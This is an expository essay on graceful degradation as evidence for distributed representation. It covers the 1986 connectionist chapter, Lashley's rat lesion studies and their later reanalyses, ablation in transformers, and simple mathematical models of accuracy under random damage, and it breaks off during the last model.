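# Graceful degradation as evidence of distributed representation, from Lashley's rats to transformers

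## What graceful degradation and distributed representation mean

Graceful degradation is a gradual fall in performance as damage to a system increases. Engineers value it for its own sake, but researchers in neuroscience, psychology and artificial neural networks also use it as evidence of how a system stores knowledge. The argument is that a system which fails gradually under damage has its knowledge spread over many elements, with none reserved for any one item. Karl Lashley argued similarly in the 1920s from rats with damaged brains. He proposed that impairment depends on how much cortex is lost (mass action) and that any intact part of an area can do the work of the whole (equipotentiality). The connectionists of the 1980s, who modelled the mind with networks of simple neuron-like units, made graceful degradation a standard argument for their models. A similar argument now appears in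 work on large language models.

### Four animals, four units

Suppose a network has to represent four animals with four units, each on (1) or off (0). The simplest scheme is a local representation, which dedicates one unit to each animal. In a distributed representation, each entity is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit helps represent many entities. This is the usual definition, and it comes from *Distributed Representations*, a 1986 chapter by Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart.

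| Animal | Local code | Distributed code |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1000 | 1100 |
| Dog | 0100 | 0011 |
| Horse | 0010 | 1010 |
| Cow | 0001 | 0101 |

In the right-hand column, the first unit is on for both cat and horse, and the second is on for both cat and cow. No unit represents only one animal.

Suppose the first unit is silenced, so that it stays at 0, and the rest of the network identifies each animal by the closest stored pattern. Under the local code, the network can no longer identify the cat but still identifies the other three animals, so it is 75% correct. Under the distributed code, dog and cow are unchanged because the first unit was already off for both. Cat becomes 0100, which differs by one digit from both its own pattern and cow's. Horse becomes 0010, which is equally close to horse and dog. The network has a 50% chance of identifying each of these two correctly, so its average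 accuracy is again 75%.

The average loss is the same in both cases, but in the first one animal is lost completely, while in the second two become unreliable. Hinton and colleagues saw the second pattern in a small trained network, where removing a unit typically raised the error rate a little for several words and wiped out none. Overall accuracy can't distinguish the two patterns. If a local code had one dedicated unit for each of a thousand animals, each removal would lower accuracy by only a tenth of a percentage point, so accuracy would decline smoothly even though each removal erased an animal completely.

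Toughness was not the main reason Hinton and colleagues gave for distributed codes, either. They cared a good deal about efficiency, and their best example is coarse coding, in which each unit responds to a wide range of inputs and the ranges overlap. Take a dot somewhere on a plane, and $n$ units that each switch on when the dot falls inside a circular zone of radius $r$, with the zones scattered at random. Move the dot along a straight line and the pattern of active units changes every time the dot crosses the edge of a zone. The line cuts every zone whose centre lies within $r$ of it, so the number of positions the code can tell apart grows as $nr$. In a space of $k$ dimensions it grows as $nr^{k-1}$. Doubling the radius in six dimensions therefore makes the code 32 times as accurate, even though each unit has become vaguer. With small separate zones, one per unit, accuracy grows only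 as the $k$th root of $n$. (The trick works only while the features to be coded are sparse. Crowd many dots together and the wide zones blur them.)

Because accuracy is proportional to $n$, losing a random tenth of the coarse zones reduces precision by about a tenth across the whole plane. Losing a tenth of the separate zones creates blind spots where those zones were and leaves precision unchanged elsewhere.

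### Distribution, redundancy and modules

Distributed representation is different from redundancy, which means that more than one component can do the same job. If each animal has two dedicated units instead of one, any single unit can fail without loss of function, but the code is just as local as before.

A distributed code can also degrade far less gracefully than a local one. Suppose four on-off units represent sixteen animals, using all sixteen possible patterns. Each unit is on for eight animals, so the code is highly distributed. Silencing one unit leaves eight pairs of animals that can't be told apart, and accuracy falls to 50%. Silencing a second reduces it to 25%. A local code with sixteen units would lose only one animal in sixteen each time. The distributed code does worse because it has no unused patterns. The four-animal code in the table used only four of the sixteen patterns,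 and any three of its units can still separate all four animals if the rest of the network ignores the dead unit rather than reading it as "off".

The philosopher Tim van Gelder surveyed the meanings of "distributed" in 1991, and LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations* summarizes his findings. In one common sense, a representation is distributed if it is extended, meaning that it uses many units for each item. Van Gelder wanted a stronger condition, superposition, in which different items use the same units or connection strengths to varying degrees. According to LibreTexts, resistance to damage comes from extension, because losing one of an item's many units is not catastrophic. A network with two dedicated units for each animal would have extended representations without superposition. The 1986 definition requires both many units per item and many items per unit, so damage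 tolerance is direct evidence only of the first.

A system can store knowledge in distributed form and still have modules, parts that specialise in different jobs. Hinton and colleagues made this point explicitly. They proposed that different modules handle different things, such as mental images and sentence structures, and that the distributed patterns lie inside the modules, an arrangement they called "local at a global scale but global at a local scale". Such a system can look distributed or modular, depending on the damage. Scattered losses inside one module produce a gradual decline, while the loss of the whole module abolishes one ability and spares the rest. Neuropsychologists have traditionally looked for modules through double dissociations, pairs of cases in which one patient has lost ability A but kept B and another has lost B but kept A. The definition of a distributed code does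 not rule out such a pair.

### From spare processors to the mind

The phrase "graceful degradation" comes from fault-tolerant computing, where systems survived failures because their parts were interchangeable. *D825* (Anderson, Hoffman and colleagues, 1962) describes a military computer that Burroughs had built for the Naval Research Laboratory. Its users needed at least part of the machine running at all times, even during maintenance. The designers used up to four identical computer modules and up to sixteen identical memory modules, connected through a switch. Any computer module could run the operating system when needed, and when a module failed, the machine kept working, "perhaps at a reduced rate". The designers had rejected a single computer because any failure would disable it, and a master computer directing several others because losing the master would stop everything.

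Five years later, Alonso, Hopkins and Thaler (1967) used the name as well as the idea, still in quotation marks, for a multiprocessor that could keep working when processors malfunctioned or were removed. Reliability engineers went on to use "gracefully degrading" for machines that keep all their working units busy and redistribute the tasks when one fails, as opposed to machines that keep spares. Both designs rely on redundancy. One processor can replace another because they are the same, and no piece of knowledge needs to be stored as a pattern across them.

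In cognitive science, graceful degradation came up in work on attention. In 1975, Donald Norman and Daniel Bobrow asked how mental performance depends on the resources available to a process, such as effort. The *Course Handout* on resource allocation theory reproduces their curve. In its upper part, performance rises quickly as resources are added, then more slowly, and finally levels off. The process is resource-limited until performance levels off and data-limited after that, when only better input would help. The same curve shows performance declining gradually as resources shrink.

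David Marr, who studied vision as information processing, made graceful degradation an explicit design principle for handling poor input. In *Vision* (1982), he required that poorer data should still allow "the delivery of at least some of the answer" wherever possible. For instance, a rough two-dimensional description of a drawing should let the system compute a rough three-dimensional one.

Graceful degradation can mean tolerance of poor input or tolerance of internal damage, and a system can have either without the other. A spelling corrector that runs on a single processor handles typing errors well but stops working when the processor fails. The two kinds of tolerance are more closely related in connectionist memories, which can retrieve an item from a partial and even partly wrong description because the active units fill in the rest of the pattern. An inactive unit affects those units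 in the same way whether the description left it out or an experimenter destroyed it. But Lashley's argument and its successors concern damage, so good performance on blurred or incomplete input doesn't help establish their premise.

### Transformers and ablation

A lesion is damage to a brain, and connectionists borrowed the word for deliberately removing units or connections from a simulated network. Researchers who study today's trained networks more often use the word ablation, which means removing or neutralising a component to see what happens.

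Most of the networks discussed here are transformers, the design behind nearly all large language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token's position. The vector passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds to it. This running total is called the residual stream.

Two kinds of component do the adding. An attention head moves information between positions. For each position it computes how much weight every available position should get, blends information from them in those proportions, and adds the blend to the stream. Several heads work side by side in each layer. A feed-forward layer (also known as a multilayer perceptron, or MLP) then works on each position separately. It contains a large number of neurons. Neuron $i$ takes on an activation $a_i$ that depends on the current stream,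 and adds its own fixed vector $v_i$ in proportion to that activation. Leaving out some rescaling steps, one layer of a typical transformer turns the stream $x$ into $x''$ like this:

$$x' = x + \sum_h \text{head}_h(x), \qquad x'' = x' + \sum_i a_i(x')\,v_i$$

After the last layer the model converts the final vector into a score for every possible next token.

Since the stream is a sum, ablating a head or a neuron removes one term. Every later component then reads the altered sum, so its output changes too. These changes sometimes add to the damage, but they can also partly replace the missing effect within the same computation, which researchers call self-repair.

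Researchers must also choose what to put in place of the missing term. Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero, while mean ablation sets it to the component's average output over some body of text. The two can give very different results. For example, a neuron's activation might stay between 4.9 and 5.1 whatever the text. The neuron carries almost no information, but the later layers were trained with that nearly constant value present. Setting it to zero shifts the stream to values those layers never received in training, and performance may drop sharply. Substituting the mean changes almost nothing. A large drop under zero ablation can therefore come from the unfamiliar input, even if the component did no work specific to the task.

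An ablation curve plots performance against the number of components removed. Its shape depends on the order of removal. Random removal, averaged over many runs, estimates the effect of typical damage. Removing the most important components first tests for weak points, and it can severely impair a network that tolerates random removal well. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) describes earlier findings from targeted removal, in which ablating a sparse set of neurons greatly impaired arithmetic but left many other abilities comparatively unaffected. Targeted removal needs a control, such as removing an equal number of other neurons.

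How gradual the degradation looks also depends on the measure of performance. Accuracy measures only whether the right answer has the top score. The right answer can lose most of its lead over the runner-up without changing accuracy, and then a few more deletions can make the model fail. A plot of the probability assigned to the right answer would have shown the decline from the start.

### Heuristic ensembles and unified mechanisms

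Researchers now disagree about what kind of procedure a network with such a curve has learned. A heuristic ensemble solves a task by adding up many narrow rules, each valid for some inputs. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), a study of how language models do sums, gave this idea its popular name, a "bag of heuristics". A unified mechanism is a single algorithm, or a single internal model of the domain, that the network uses for every input.

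To compute 143 + 75, a unified mechanism might add the digits column by column and carry where necessary, as children learn at school. An ensemble might contain one rule that favours answers ending in 8 whenever the two numbers end in 3 and 5, and another that favours answers between 210 and 225 whenever the first number is near 140 and the second near 75. Neither rule can add, but 218 is the only answer that both favour, much as overlapping coarse zones together locate a dot.

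An ensemble of rules need not be a distributed representation. If each rule had its own neuron, the representation would be local at the level of rules. The arithmetic neurons in language models seem to fall between local and distributed. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* describes individual neurons that respond to specific arithmetic patterns, and says that one neuron may take part in several heuristics. The connectionists took gradual failure as a sign that items share units, whereas in the newer argument it is a sign that the work is divided among many rules, whether or not those rules share units.

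If many rules each contribute a little, deleting one should harm only the inputs it served, so performance should decline gradually as more are deleted. The parts of a single algorithm depend on one another, so deleting one should spoil the answer for nearly every input.

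## Lashley's lesion experiments on rats

In the 1920s researchers usually pictured a habit as a path through the nervous system. Impulses travelled from the sense organs to the muscles through a particular chain of nerve cells, much as a telephone call runs along one set of wires. A cut should therefore abolish the habit if it broke that chain and otherwise have no effect.

In 1902 the American psychologist Shepherd Ivory Franz published a study of cats that had learned to escape from a puzzle box before he removed parts of their cortex, the brain's outer layer. Cats with frontal damage could no longer escape, but some quickly relearned how without the missing tissue. This gave Franz reason to doubt that the habit depended on one particular part of the cortex. According to W. W. Norton's textbook chapter *Memory and the Equipotentiality Debate*, Lashley began working with Franz in 1915, learned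 surgery from him, and later operated on large numbers of rats by himself.

In some rats, Lashley only cut connections between regions of cortex. In *Basic Neural Mechanisms in Behavior* (1930), he reported that long cuts rarely caused any symptom unless they also destroyed a good deal of tissue. The most capable rat he had ever studied had a cut running the length of each hemisphere. These results count against the idea that each habit depends on a particular connection between cortical regions.

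### Train, operate, retrain

In the main experiment, Lashley trained a rat until it had mastered a task, destroyed part of its cortex, and measured how much practice it needed to master the task again. Thomas (1970), in *Mass Function and Equipotentiality*, quotes the procedure from Lashley's 1929 book, *Brain Mechanisms and Intelligence*. A rat ran the maze five times a day until it had made ten runs in a row without an error. It rested for ten days and then trained to the same standard again, which gave Lashley a measure of ordinary forgetting. He operated immediately afterward, waited another ten days and retrained the rat, stopping at 150 trials if it still hadn't succeeded. Extra errors in this last round measured the lesion's effect.

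In other experiments, Lashley operated first and trained the rats afterwards, which tests learning rather than memory. Either way, he sliced the brain after the rat's death, traced the damage from each slice onto a standard diagram of the cortex, and calculated the percentage of the surface that was missing.

Lashley (1926), in *Studies of Cerebral Function in Learning*, had already applied the method to vision. His rats had to choose a lit alley, which led to food, over a dark one, where they were punished. He compared the retraining test to the "savings" method in human memory research. A subject who fails a test outright may still relearn the material faster than a beginner, so some trace must have survived. In one check for whether the rats were following warmth instead of light, he swapped the lights just as a rat entered the lit alley, which left a hot dark bulb in one alley and a cold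 lit one in the other.

Lashley had less protection against his own expectations, since he knew roughly how large each lesion was while he trained the rat. His only defence was that he had badly misjudged the size of five lesions, and those five rats had behaved as would be expected from their actual damage.

### Mass action and equipotentiality

Lashley drew two principles from this work, equipotentiality and mass action. Equipotentiality is the ability of intact tissue to take over the functions of lost tissue. Mass action limits this ability, because the efficiency of a complex function "may be reduced in proportion to the extent of brain injury" (Lashley 1929, reproduced by W. W. Norton). Loss of the maze habit should therefore depend on the amount of tissue missing rather than its location.

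In his 1930 lecture, Lashley called specialisation in the cortex "an indisputable fact" and argued that it came in degrees. He considered the visual cortex the most finely specialised. At the other extreme was the maze habit, to which every part of the cortex contributed equally. The habit of choosing the brighter alley fell in between. Only damage to the visual area abolished it, but the practice needed to restore it was closely proportional to the size of the lesion within that area.

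Some functions didn't decline gradually. In *Studies of Cerebral Function in Learning* (1933), a later paper in the same series, Lashley and Wiley collected 22 correlations between lesion size and performance from earlier experiments. Thirteen were above 0.50, six were below 0.10, and three were in between. Pattern vision was among those near zero, and Lashley regarded it as all-or-nothing, dependent on a critical area. But a correlation of zero can also mean that damage has no effect. For example, no lesion of the cortex slowed rats in learning to open a box by pressing two platforms, once Lashley had allowed for motor problems.

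Lashley wrote that if the loss of a habit depends on the amount of damage and not its location, then either the cells specialised for that habit are scattered evenly through the cortex or there are no such cells. These results therefore don't settle whether a memory has cells of its own, because a local code with evenly scattered units would give the same result as a distributed one.

Rats with larger lesions formed new maze habits more slowly after surgery and retained them less well. Lashley thought this proved that the speed of learning depended on the total mass of tissue and that memory could not be "a function of individual cells". The evidence doesn't prove this, because a system of local traces could also learn slowly and forget easily after a lesion. A smaller cortex has fewer cells to dedicate to particular memories and room for fewer copies of each one.

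Lashley's better evidence came from what animals and patients lost after brain damage, rather than how much they lost. He reviewed their symptoms and argued that no lesion ever destroys one memory or one skilled movement alone. Patients with aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage, have trouble with a whole functional group of words rather than particular ones. Hinton and colleagues later found a similar pattern when they removed units from a trained network. However, Lashley gave no counts, and a lesion big enough to see destroys a great many cells at once, so even a memory with its own small set of cells would rarely disappear by itself.

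### Errors double with every tenth of the cortex

The early experiments used few rats, so Lashley and L. E. Wiley wanted enough animals to determine the shape of the relationship between lesion size and maze errors. They operated on 127 rats and kept 60 normal ones for comparison. Each rat learned one of four mazes and then a fifth maze, which had eight blind alleys and was the same for all the rats. Electrical contacts in the floor recorded the errors, and the experimenters reconstructed the lesions without looking at the training records.

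For the fifth maze, they fitted this curve:

$$E = 38.39\,e^{0.0698L}$$

Here $E$ is the number of errors a rat makes in learning the maze, leaving out its first run, and $L$ is the percentage of cortex destroyed. Since $e^{0.698}$ is almost exactly 2, errors double with each further 10 per cent of cortex lost. The averages follow the curve fairly well:

| Cortex destroyed | Average errors | Curve at the middle of the band |
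|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 38 |
| Under 10% | 53 | 54 |
| 10–19% | 143 | 109 |
| 20–29% | 293 | 220 |
| 30–39% | 449 | 442 |
| 40–49% | 964 | 888 |

Lashley and Wiley put little weight on the last band, which contained few rats, and none on the exact form of the curve. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone had just fitted a quite different formula to Lashley's 1929 results, $k = aC^6$, in which learning efficiency $k$ is proportional to the sixth power of the amount of intact cortex $C$.

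The two formulas are hard to tell apart in practice. If errors are inversely proportional to efficiency, a rat that loses 10 per cent of its cortex makes 1.9 times the normal number of errors under Thurstone's formula and 2.0 times under the exponential. At 20 per cent the figures are 3.8 and 4.0, and at 30 per cent they are 8.5 and 8.1. The formulas differ clearly only around 50 per cent, where Thurstone's gives 64 times the normal errors and the exponential gives 33, and very few rats had lesions that large.

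Either way, impairment was not "in proportion" to the damage, as the 1929 principle had it. On the fitted curve the first tenth of the cortex costs a rat about 39 extra errors, while going from 40 to 50 per cent costs it more than 600. The decline is smooth, but it is only gentle at the start. (Measured as efficiency, the same curve looks quite different: each further tenth halves whatever efficiency is left, so the first tenth does the most harm.)

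Lashley and Wiley also found no critical lesion size. Even rats with lesions under 10 per cent of the cortex made about one and a half times as many errors as normal rats. Earlier studies had suggested that damage had little effect until it reached 15 or 20 per cent of the cortex, and a large effect beyond that.

However, the procedure made the curve look somewhat smoother by excluding some rats. A few operated rats sat in the maze for 12 to 18 hours without reaching the food, and Lashley and Wiley discarded them because they couldn't tell whether such an animal was unable to learn. This happened most often after large lesions, so the discarded rats were probably the ones that had failed most abruptly. Lashley and Wiley checked that the surviving groups had similar lesions and doubted that the exclusions mattered much for comparing one maze with another, but the curve still omits those failures.

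Error counts also make it hard to tell slow learning from no learning. Training on the fifth maze stopped after 100 trials, and by then 47 of the operated rats, more than a third, had not met the experiment's standard for learning, which was ten perfect runs in a row. The curve shows these failures only as higher error counts.

### The rats that didn't fit

Individual rats varied enormously around these averages. One rat that had lost 25.3 per cent of its cortex made 17 errors in the fifth maze, about half the normal average, while another that had lost 25.4 per cent made 874 errors. Lashley and Wiley listed fourteen rats that did far better than expected from their lesions, and could match nearly every one with a rat that had a practically identical lesion but performed poorly.

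They couldn't explain this. Chance seemed unlikely, because an operated rat that did well in one maze generally did well in the other, with correlations of 0.84 to 0.92 between the two error scores. The correlation between lesion size and errors in the fifth maze was only 0.64. Something about the damage had a consistent effect on each rat that the percentage of missing cortex only partly captured.

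The Dutch physiologist Frederik Buytendijk repeated Lashley's experiment on at least twenty rats and published the results in 1932. Gruevska (2022) reconstructs the accompanying correspondence in *Analysis and/or Interpretation in Neurophysiology*. Buytendijk's results were largely similar to Lashley's, but his operated rats varied so much, especially those that had lost over a quarter of the cortex, that he considered average figures "inadmissible". He wanted to watch each animal. One of his rats took the same path at the same speed as a healthy rat, but its movements no longer ran smoothly into one another, a difference that would not have shown up in an error count.

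His objection to averages matters here, because averaging over animals that each fail abruptly, at different lesion sizes, can produce a smooth curve. Lashley himself later suspected that smoothing learning curves might be "chiefly a device for concealing their meaning", in unpublished notes, probably from around 1950, that Liggieri (2026) quotes in *The Influence of "Background Theories"*. He was writing about curves of performance against practice, but the same worry applies to curves of performance against damage.

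Buytendijk also objected that heat from the instruments experimenters often used to destroy tissue could disturb the blood supply and kill or disable cells well beyond the visible wound. This damage would not show under a microscope, so in a brain as small as a rat's, the real lesion might be considerably larger than the measured one.

Lashley agreed in a letter of reply that differences between rats with nearly identical lesions were the most puzzling question. He added a case of his own, in which 49 of 50 rats given the same injury had lost detailed vision and one had kept it. But he wrote that unknown disturbances "could only obscure but not produce such a consistent relationship".

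That is a good answer if the hidden damage was random. If it grew with the size of the burn, it would have contributed to the relationship and could have made the curve steeper than the visible lesions alone would have. Large lesions also tend to injure structures under the cortex. Lashley and Wiley ruled out this version of the problem by recalculating their correlations without the rats that had significant damage there, which barely changed the results.

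### Longer mazes

If a habit consists of many separate pieces, brain damage might most impair the habits with the most pieces. Lashley's 1929 results suggested this. He used mazes with one, three and eight blind alleys, and their relative difficulty was 1 : 2.2 : 6.5 for normal rats and 1 : 3.5 : 20.6 for rats with lesions. But the three mazes had different layouts, so the longer ones may have been harder for reasons besides their length.

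Lashley and Wiley removed that problem by building one long maze and closing off sections of it, which gave them mazes with 4, 8, 12 and 16 blind alleys on the same plan. A separate group of rats learned each maze.

| Blind alleys | Average errors, normal rats | Average errors, operated rats | Operated ÷ normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 22 | 247 | 11 |
| 8 | 67 | 921 | 14 |
| 12 | 86 | 1,039 | 12 |
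| 16 | 121 | 1,383 | 11 |

The errors of normal rats rose in the ratio 1 : 3.0 : 3.9 : 5.5 and those of operated rats in the ratio 1 : 3.7 : 4.2 : 5.6. Damage multiplied the errors by roughly the same amount in every maze, so the 1929 finding was not replicated. When Lashley and Wiley left out rats with lesions above 40 per cent, the operated rats did slightly worse on the longer mazes (1 : 3.0 : 4.6 : 6.2), but the difference was not statistically significant. The averages are fragile because three of the 34 operated rats made more than half of all the errors in the longest maze.

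This result counts against the idea that a lesion leaves a rat with a smaller memory store, which can hold a short maze but not a long one. If that were so, the longest maze should have been disproportionately hard. The result does little to settle whether the turns of a maze are learned separately or share the same cells. If the rat learns each turn separately and damage makes every turn eleven times as hard, errors will be eleven times as high in every maze. The same will happen if all the turns share the same cells and damage makes the whole cortex learn that much more slowly. The experiment varied the number of parts in the task, and these need not correspond to parts of the brain.

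If rats learned each turn separately, this might have affected the number of trials they needed to achieve ten perfect runs. A rat that gets each turn right nine times in ten will complete a maze with four blind alleys perfectly about two times in three, but a maze with sixteen less than one time in five. The number of trials needed should therefore rise steeply with maze length, especially for impaired rats. But Lashley and Wiley stopped training at 150 trials, and so many operated rats reached that limit in the longer mazes that it would have hidden any such rise.

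They left the wider question open because their mazes all followed a simple alternation of left and right turns and differed only in length. They thought that tasks of different kinds might still show an effect that these mazes had not.

### Several senses, several sites

In 1930 the psychologist Walter Hunter argued for a simpler explanation of mass action. A rat can find its way through a maze by sight, smell, touch and the feel of its own movements, and these senses have separate areas in the cortex. A small lesion removes one set of cues and the rat gets by on the others, but a larger lesion removes several. Errors then rise with the size of the lesion, and its location matters little so long as each sense contributes about equally. Lashley's averages could therefore arise even if every cue had a fixed place in the brain.

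This is a serious rival explanation because it accounts for a gradual decline using only strictly local parts. It could also explain the scatter, because damage to the visual area would badly impair a rat that relied mainly on sight but barely affect one that relied on the feel of its movements.

Earlier experiments that removed the senses themselves had already provided evidence against this explanation. Lashley had reported in his lecture that blinding a trained rat did not affect its maze habit. Destroying the visual cortex did abolish the habit, even in rats that had been blind throughout training and so had no visual cues to lose. He and a colleague, Miss Ball, also cut the sensory pathways in the spinal cord and removed all external guides to direction once the rat was facing the right way in the starting box. The rats still ran the maze as before. Lashley and Wiley later used the same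 kind of evidence against the idea that individual rats rely on different senses. They found that losing a sense did little harm to maze learning compared with losing the cortex that served it.

Lashley's experiment on blind rats shows that the visual cortex does something for a maze habit besides seeing, so Hunter's explanation fails in its simple form. But Lashley also needed every other area to do the same thing, which the experiment doesn't show. The visual area might help a rat keep track of where it is from touch and smell, while another area holds the sequence of turns. Damage to either would then add errors, and larger lesions would do more harm because they damage both. Lashley and Wiley considered whether sensory areas contribute in some way other than through the senses, but rejected the idea for lack of direct evidence, which is a weaker reason than evidence against it.

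### Does location matter?

Comparing equal lesions in different places can distinguish equipotentiality from any theory of specialised areas. Lashley and Wiley did this with rats whose damage lay almost entirely in a single area. The average lesion in each group was about 16 per cent of the cortex. In the fifth maze, rats with damage to the motor area averaged 154 errors, those with damage to the visual area 157, and those with damage to the area for bodily sensation 173. Rats with damage to the auditory area averaged only 92 errors, and normal rats averaged 33.

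Three of the four areas therefore looked equal, but the experiment could have missed a considerable difference between them. Each group had only 11 to 14 rats, and in most groups the standard deviation was around 200 errors, larger than the average. Lashley and Wiley concluded that damage anywhere in the cortex slows learning, and called their evidence on exact equipotentiality "inconclusive".

Roger Thomas later reanalysed the 1929 memory experiment, using the scores and lesion drawings that Lashley had published for every rat. Lashley had concluded that lesions under 15 per cent rarely caused serious loss, wherever they were. Thomas compared each group's errors before and after surgery and found a significant loss in the five rats with lesions of 9.7 to 11.0 per cent. All five lesions were in the parieto-occipital region, towards the back of the upper surface.

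Thomas then divided the thirteen rats with lesions of 11.6 to 14.9 per cent of the cortex by the location of the damage. The five with parieto-occipital damage made significantly more errors after surgery, as did four with parietal damage that extended forwards or to the side. The remaining four, with little or no damage in the parietal region, showed no significant change. Some rats in Lashley's series had lost up to 31 per cent of the cortex and still made few errors, and his composite drawing of their lesions showed the same region largely intact. Lashley had noticed this but dismissed it, because many rats that lost the habit also had the region intact. Thomas pointed out that this shows only that damage elsewhere can also abolish the habit. The parietal region could still matter more than the others.

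These groups are very small, and Thomas drew the boundaries between them after the fact. Lesion size also still mattered within the region, since five rats with parieto-occipital lesions of under 5 per cent showed no loss. But the reanalysis produced a prediction, which Thomas and Weir (1975) tested on 22 new rats in *The effects of lesions in the frontal or posterior association cortex*, using Lashley's maze and following his procedure as closely as they could.

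Six rats received small parietal lesions, six received lesions on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, five received lesions at the frontal pole, and five had a sham operation that left the brain intact. The parietal and inner frontal groups made significantly more errors after surgery than before, while the other two groups made slightly fewer. Since the parietal and frontal-pole lesions were of comparable size, between about 5 and 10 per cent of the cortex, the difference between those two groups must come from the location of the lesions.

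The losses were small compared with those of Lashley's rats with lesions above 15 per cent, so the amount of damage still matters. But the case for equipotentiality had rested mainly on this maze, and the parts of the cortex were not interchangeable in remembering it. Lashley's measurements could not have revealed the inner frontal effect, because he left out the inner surfaces of the hemispheres when he calculated how much cortex a rat had lost.

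### The search for the engram

Lashley summed up 33 years of this work in a 1950 article, "In Search of the Engram". An engram is the physical trace of a memory. Macmillan's psychology textbook quotes him as saying the experiments had yielded "a good bit of information about what and where memory is not". He sometimes felt, reviewing the evidence, that "learning just is not possible", but in the next sentence, quoted in the encyclopedia entry *Lashley, Karl (1890-1958)*, he conceded that learning does sometimes occur.

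Lashley's formal conclusion was more moderate than the one textbooks tend to attribute to him. According to the abstract of *Fifty years since Lashley's In search of the Engram* (2001), he concluded that memories are distributed "within functional areas of the cortex". The areas themselves could still differ, much as in Hinton and colleagues' later proposal of distributed patterns inside specialised modules. His conclusion would also fit Thomas's findings if the parietal region is one such area.

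But lesion size and error counts cannot establish even this weaker claim. W. W. Norton describes a redundancy hypothesis that the brain stores each memory in several places, and in more places as the memory becomes better established. A lesion would then remove some copies and leave others, and a larger lesion would remove more, even if each copy had its own cells.

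## The mathematics of performance under random damage

Lashley's curves could have come from memories that share cells, from spare copies, or from averaging over animals that each failed abruptly. Small mathematical models help distinguish these explanations because their builders know exactly how they store information. In the five models below, damage destroys each part independently with probability $p$, so a lesion destroys a fraction $p$ of the parts on average. Each curve shows the average score as a function of $p$. Several formulas use $\Phi(z)$, the probability that a normally distributed variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is below $z$.

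### A memory that shares its connections

The usual distributed example is the linear associative memory. One output unit has to learn the right answer, +1 or −1, for each of $P$ patterns, and every pattern sets $N$ input units to +1 or −1 at random. Training on pattern $\mu$ adds the product of the input $x_i^\mu$ and the answer $y^\mu$ to each connection, so connection $i$ ends up with the strength

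$$w_i=\sum_{\mu=1}^{P} y^\mu x_i^\mu$$

Every connection holds a little of every pattern, which is superposition in van Gelder's sense. Real neurons are not linear, but *Reply to Grossberg* (Anderson and Silverstein, 1978) defended partly linear models as deliberate oversimplifications, citing cells whose firing rate rises roughly in proportion to their input over much of its range.

To recall pattern 1, the output unit multiplies each input by its connection strength, adds up the results and answers with the sign of the total. The total splits into two pieces:

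$$\sum_i w_i x_i^1 = N y^1+\sum_{\mu\neq 1} y^\mu\sum_i x_i^\mu x_i^1$$

The first piece is the right answer, $N$ times over. The second is crosstalk from the other patterns. It contains $N(P-1)$ terms of +1 or −1 that mostly cancel, leaving noise with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{N(P-1)}$. Now destroy a fraction $p$ of the inputs. The signal falls to $(1-p)N$, but the noise shrinks too, to $\sqrt{(1-p)N(P-1)}$, so

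$$\text{signal-to-noise ratio}=\sqrt{\frac{(1-p)N}{P-1}},\qquad \text{error}=\Phi\!\left(-\sqrt{\frac{(1-p)N}{P-1}}\right)$$

With 1,000 inputs and 101 patterns, the signal-to-noise ratio before damage is 3.16 and the output is wrong about 0.08% of the time. Destroying half the inputs raises the error to 1.3%, and destroying nine-tenths of them raises it to 16%.

Much of this robustness comes from the memory's light load rather than from distributed storage itself. When the same memory stores 1,001 patterns, it is wrong 16% of the time when intact and 24% of the time with half its inputs gone. Load and damage are interchangeable in the formula, so losing half the inputs does as much harm as doubling the number of competing patterns.

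It hardly matters which inputs a lesion destroys. In a version with 100 output units, two lesions that each destroyed half the inputs would typically give error rates within a few tenths of a percentage point of each other, with the errors scattered over many patterns.

### One unit per item

A table with a dedicated unit for each of 1,000 items keeps only the items whose units survive. If each unit fails with probability $p$, average accuracy is $1-p$, which falls in a straight line from 100% to zero as $p$ increases. If the failures are independent, accuracy at $p=0.5$ has a standard deviation of only 1.6 percentage points, so an experimenter who repeated the lesion would keep getting results near 50%.

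In *The Devil and the Network*, Biswas and Venkatesh describe a "folk theorem" that damage to components does little harm to a neural network, except in networks with "grandmother cells", where losing such a cell is fatal. This exception holds for the single item that a cell represents, but not for average accuracy over a thousand items.

Storing copies makes the local table even more robust to damage. If each item has $r$ units and any one is enough to recall it, accuracy after a fraction $p$ of units is destroyed is $1-p^r$. With ten copies, accuracy is 99.9% when half the units are destroyed and 65% when nine-tenths are. The curve is nearly flat at first and bends downwards later, much like the linear memory's, even though items share no units.

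### A vote of weak rules

Suppose instead that $n$ separate rules each vote on a yes-or-no question, that each is right with probability $q$, and that their mistakes are independent. For odd $n$, the majority is right with probability

$$\sum_{j>n/2}\binom{n}{j}q^j(1-q)^{n-j}\;\approx\;\Phi\!\left(\frac{(q-\tfrac12)\sqrt n}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}\right)$$

If each of 101 rules is independently right 60% of the time, their majority vote is right about 98% of the time. A lesion that leaves 51 rules reduces accuracy to 93%, one that leaves 11 reduces it to 75%, and one that leaves a single rule reduces it to 60%.

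The approximation on the right has the same form as the memory's formula. Damage leaves $(1-p)n$ rules, so the number inside $\Phi$ again shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{1-p}$. An ensemble of 241 rules would match the linear memory almost exactly, with errors of about 0.08% when intact, 1.2% with half the rules gone and 15% with nine-tenths gone.

This is because the linear memory is itself a vote. Each connection pushes the output towards one answer or the other, and in the example above it pushes the right way about 54% of the time. A thousand such pushes, some stronger than others, add up to a reliable decision. The curve depends on the number of roughly independent contributions and how good each one is, not on whether they are separate rules or connections that each store 101 patterns.

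This result depends heavily on the rules making independent errors. If their errors have a correlation of 0.1, 101 rules reach only about 73% accuracy, because additional rules mostly repeat the errors of the others. Cutting the ensemble to 51 rules lowers accuracy only to about 72%, and cutting it to 11 lowers it to about 68%. The correlated ensemble is worse at the task than the independent one but has a flatter curve, so flatness alone is a poor measure of a system's useful redundancy.

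Damage overturns close votes first, so an answer that 51 of the 101 rules get right is lost before one that 70 get right. Sometimes damage overturns a vote that the majority had wrong, so a lesion can correct an answer. The linear memory can gain correct answers in the same way, but the table can't, because an item stays lost once its unit is destroyed.

### One indispensable unit

Suppose a task depends entirely on one of a system's 1,000 parts. A random lesion spares that part with probability $1-p$, so the average score is $1-p$, the same straight line as for the table.

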